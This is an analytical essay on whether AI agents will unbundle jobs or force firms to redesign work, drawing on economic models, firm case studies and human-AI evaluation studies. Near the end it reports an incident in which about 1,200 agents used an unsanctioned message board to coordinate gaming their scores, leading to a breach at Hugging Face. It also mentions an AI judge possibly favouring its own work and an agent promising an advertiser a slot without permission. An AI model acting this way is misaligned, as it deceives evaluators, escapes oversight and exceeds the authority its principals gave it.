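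Unpredictable demand can make a bundle strong. A customer who calls about a bug may turn out to have a much harder problem with their account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that has used a specialized AI model for two years. People there still handle the delicate parts of conversations, such as noticing what a customer isn't saying. A senior manager told Wu that separating these parts from the routine ones would require too much switching between AI and people.

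Doing one task can also make someone better at another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) describes a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, but the programmer debugs unfamiliar code at half the speed, debugging takes the whole day and AI saves no time. Garicano adds that blame is hard to assign when AI drafts something and a person signs it, so clients and regulators want one person to be responsible for all of the work.

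Garicano cites the example of travel agents, whose employment has fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, which Garicano attributes to machines taking over the weak part of the bundle. A reader of Silicon Continent pointed out in a comment that the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents had left.

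Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, turn the argument into a model of a job with two tasks. AI either helps with one task or does it alone, and a person always does the other. In weak bundles, automation starts to replace labour once demand is inelastic enough, meaning customers buy little more when the price falls.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a person always keeps one task. If an agent could handle both the bug and the account problem, the firm wouldn't have to separate them, and the cost of separating them would no longer protect workers. The Hangzhou manager was describing AI that still needs people for the delicate parts, and agents' rising scores on simulated workdays are a reason to doubt that it always will.

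The argument also depends on handing work between people and AI staying expensive. Garicano recognizes this in a July 2026 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), where he says that the real threat to workers is unbundling and that only shells of jobs will remain if coordination costs fall. That possibility is also the best reply to Garicano, because people who want to redesign work around agents hope to lower those costs.

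### Authority and conflicting interests

Garicano has another argument, which doesn't depend on the cost of splitting jobs. People in an organization have legitimate goals that conflict, and somebody has to decide who loses. A construction contract may set a deadline in March but not cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The manager settles it using what the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore call *residual decision rights*, the authority to decide whatever contracts and procedures leave open.

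Garicano thinks that whoever holds decision rights has to know things that people won't share widely, because doing so would weaken their bargaining position. The holder must also face consequences for a bad decision, and the people affected have to accept the process as fair. A firm can fire a manager, and a customer can sue one, but neither can do this to an agent. Garicano concedes that AI could acquire this standing in principle. But the courts, licences and registries that support human managers took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalents.

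This is a good argument that some person must remain responsible, but it is much less informative about how many people a firm needs. One manager could answer for the decisions of a hundred agents, perhaps after reading very few of those decisions. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that lets each manager oversee more work. In the model, the gains can spread widely or go mostly to a few people, depending on who benefits from the lower coordination costs.

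### The case for redesigning the work

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most careful case for centralizing work. Hayek argued that central planners can't collect all the local knowledge they need. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that a firm can copy, and can process far more of it than a human manager could. Centralizing also simplifies communication. Ten units that all deal with one another directly need 90 links by the paper's formula, n(n − 1), or 45 if each pair counts once, but they need only ten links if they communicate through a central office.

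Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and uses two quantities to decide who should own the firm's assets:

- **λ** is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs all the assets together.
- **α** is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realize alone, from 0 to 1.

Central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could realize a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is sure to be better once central direction makes their effort more than 60% more valuable (λ > 1.6). This threshold rises when headquarters can't process everything. In the version with many managers, it doubles if headquarters can handle only half of the assets.

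The result reverses if the manager's local knowledge can't be transferred to anyone else. Headquarters then can't use the assets without the manager, and a manager who owns them has more reason to keep learning about the local business. So the case for centralizing depends on whether AI can obtain that knowledge.

The field studies suggest that workers can often put this kind of knowledge into words, since photocopier technicians and laser builders could explain much of what they knew once somebody asked the right question. But people may have good reasons not to share it. A benefits administrator who suspects that the firm wants their knowledge in order to replace them has little reason to give a full account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention other limits, including rare situations with little data and laws that reserve decisions for people. They expect the technical limits to shrink.

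Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could just as well move outwards. AI might give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a chain's headquarters, so that the owner no longer needs the chain. Goldfarb cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. This is some evidence that firms can remove the need for coordination rather than automate it, since one person has no teammates to coordinate with, but it doesn't show that one person could replace the department that carries out the idea.

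Firms can also combine jobs to avoid handovers. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models the cost of a job as the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even while the worker uses only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collecting documents and calculating service dates each take 3 hours and require different skills, each costing $2 an hour. Two specialists cost $12, plus the cost of the handover. One person with both skills costs $4 × 6 = $24, so the firm keeps two jobs unless the handover costs more than $12.

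Now suppose AI calculates the dates, and checking them takes one hour and a skill that costs only 0.5. Splitting the work between two people costs 6.5, while giving it all to one person costs 2.5 × 4 = 10. Combining the jobs now saves money if the handover costs more than 3.5. The firm could therefore eliminate a handover even if the AI never learns to do one.

For the same reason, letting AI run a whole sequence of steps can be worthwhile even if it does some of them slightly worse than a person would, according to an MIT Sloan article about this work. The benefit shrinks when steps that AI does badly interrupt the sequence, as a call to a former employee halfway through would in the merger example.

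AI doesn't always make jobs broader, though. In the model in Joshua Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, people who take over work have to reconstruct what came before. A machine can make a job easier to split if it has standardized interfaces, or broader if its operator has to know the context.

Some coordination may not be worth keeping. One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* describes a study by Ruthanne Huising in which employees mapped how their company really worked and found duplicated effort and processes whose results nobody used. An agent that carried out those processes perfectly would do well on a realistic benchmark but add nothing to the company. Mapping such work is slow, but the essay raises the possibility that AI won't need to understand an organization the way people do.

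### Firms that have tried it

The clearest examples of centralization in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper are older than current AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell stores when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

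Both firms took decisions away from local staff, so work can be redesigned this way. But sales data contain most of what someone needs to know to restock a shelf, and they would help much less in deciding whose account of a merger to believe. Both examples also describe the work as headquarters saw it. A central record can look orderly because staff do extra work to keep it that way, as the print-shop workflow system showed.

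Customer service at the payments company Klarna is a less successful example. According to The Great Reskill, Klarna began rehiring people after a centralized AI system couldn't cope with the complexity of customers' problems. Klarna called this a "dual-track approach" rather than a retreat. The account is second-hand and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence about why Klarna changed course. It also doesn't show how well a current agent would perform.

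*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) uses broader data from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Job postings that involve AI request slightly more tasks on average than other postings, and combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

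This suggests that clients are already combining work in new ways. But projects that ask for AI skills may be larger for other reasons, and a posting doesn't show how much coordination the project needed once it started. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, acknowledge that there is limited direct evidence of how AI is changing bundles of tasks inside real projects.

### Which dependencies disappear

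Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's coordination theory defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. A firm can usually manage the same dependency in several ways, so its current method is only one option. The theory helps to identify what a redesign can and can't remove.

Crowston's *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* (1997) applies this to a computer manufacturer that assigned each module of code to one engineer. Engineers therefore didn't have to coordinate changes to a shared module, a situation where pairs of agents did badly in CooperBench. But the modules still depended on one another, and engineers relied on personally knowing who used their code. The firm could have replaced that knowledge with formal interfaces and a list of users, but it would still have needed some way to manage the dependency.

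Thompson's classification, which Barres and colleagues use, has three kinds of dependency. In *pooled* interdependence, people work separately towards a common result. In *sequential* interdependence, one person's output is another's input. In *reciprocal* interdependence, each person's output affects the other's work, so they have to keep adjusting to each other. The table applies these to the merger example and adds two dependencies that come from authority and interests.

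| Dependency in the merger example | Kind | If one agent with all the records does the work | What people may still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several employees each calculate some of the dates | Pooled | Nobody has to divide the list or put it back together | Check the dates |
| The benefits administrator needs the dates to calculate benefits | Sequential | The handover disappears if the agent does both calculations | Check the final result |
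| The consultant and the employee keep revising each other's conclusions | Reciprocal | Most of the exchanges disappear if the agent has the consultant's expertise | Settle what the documents leave open |
| A manager has to approve disputed dates | Authority | The approval remains unless the firm changes its rule | Decide, and answer for the decision |
| An earlier date helps a former employee but costs the firm money | Conflicting interests | The conflict remains | Negotiate and accept the outcome |

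Involving fewer people can thus remove much of the work of handing things off, but not the dependencies between parties who want different things. The former employee and the firm are still two parties, however many agents work on the case. A benchmark builder who expects firms to redesign work should therefore prioritize testing how agents handle approval and conflicts of interest over whether they can find the right colleague.

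Replacing a team of people with a team of agents may remove less coordination work than replacing it with one agent. Barres and colleagues argue that a group of agents with different roles, knowledge and authority is itself an organization, with an organization's problems. They cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attempt to game their scores, which led to a breach of systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents could evidently coordinate, but nobody with authority had approved the attempt. Barres and colleagues also caution that organization theory assumes limits, such as how much information one person can process, that may not apply to agents.

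Faster production could increase the need for coordination. If agents write drafts and code in minutes, Barres and colleagues expect that people with interdependent work will have to adjust more often and that conditions will change faster. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that standard protocols for agents will make it much cheaper to connect the parts of a system, but that the cost of verification grows with the amount of work agents produce. If agents produce five times as many changes and each still needs the same check, checking takes five times as long.

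The evidence for this is mixed, since the code review studies by Chen and Stratton and by Awan disagree. Neither shows what happens after a firm reorganizes its reviews to suit agents.

### Testing people and agents together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the usual benchmark for a different reason, arguing that comparing AI working alone with people working alone pushes developers to build replacements for people. They want evaluators to measure how much more people achieve with AI. Tests of AI alone would remain as a cheap first screen, simulated partners would help developers improve a design, and real participants would test systems close to release.

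The first benchmark they propose uses real software issues and four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Evaluators would measure the quality and speed of the work, and whether participants were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether they learned anything.

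Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, show that such tests can change which agent looks best. They paired 93 workers with five agents for 386 sessions on professional tasks. To separate a worker's skill from an agent's, they model each score as

y = s_A + s_H + ε

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the worker's, and ε is random variation. Suppose one worker scores 80 with agent A and 70 with agent B, and another scores 60 with B and 55 with C. The model infers that A is about 10 points better than B and 15 better than C, though nobody has used both A and C.

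OpenAI's Codex did better than Anthropic's Claude Code when each worked alone, but Claude Code ranked higher when they worked with people. Claude Cowork, which runs the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface, ranked higher still. An employer who looked only at solo scores would have missed both differences.

However, Claude Code was one of the two AI judges that scored the work, and may have favoured its own. The formula also assumes that an agent helps every worker equally, so it can't show whether different agents suit beginners and experts. The tasks come from benchmarks such as GDPval, so each person worked with an agent but without colleagues.

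Kulveit and colleagues discuss the objections that studies with people are slow and expensive and that participants differ in skill. They suggest sharing the infrastructure, having the same people work under several conditions, and using simulated partners only for early screening. These suggestions are sensible but don't fully solve the problem of speed.

A more basic objection is that firms may redesign work to involve people in far fewer steps. A test of one person working closely with one agent would then measure an arrangement that firms were abandoning. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that benchmarks influence which arrangement developers aim for. That may be true, but such influence is a reason to change what developers build. It doesn't make a team score a better forecast of what firms will do.

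### What would favour each side

Customer service would be a good place to test Garicano's argument about bundles. Firms could publish how often an agent passes a case to a person and how long that person needs to understand it. If agents come to handle delicate cases without more complaints or repeat calls, the bundle was weaker than he thought. If handovers stay frequent and slow as models improve, that would support his argument.

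To test redesign more generally, researchers would have to compare firms that reorganize around agents with similar firms that add agents to their existing processes. They should count all the hours per finished piece of work, including approvals, checking and corrections months later. A fall in total hours at the reorganized firms would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. If the hours only shift from the people who did the work to the people who check it, the firms have moved the coordination rather than reduced it. Gans warns that estimates based on which tasks AI can do may be too high or too low when they ignore redesign, so researchers have to measure how job boundaries change.

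The argument about authority would be much weaker if courts and insurers accepted decisions that no particular person was responsible for, or if employees accepted an agent's ruling on who gets the wall first. Better benchmark scores alone wouldn't refute it.

Benchmark builders could run the same simulated workday in two versions. One would keep the firm's current division of labour. In the other, the agent would have all the records and do its colleagues' routine work, but people would keep their decision rights and conflicting interests. If a failure occurs only in the first version, a firm might avoid it by reorganizing. If the agent still promises the advertiser a slot without permission in the second version, reorganizing the work didn't fix that problem.
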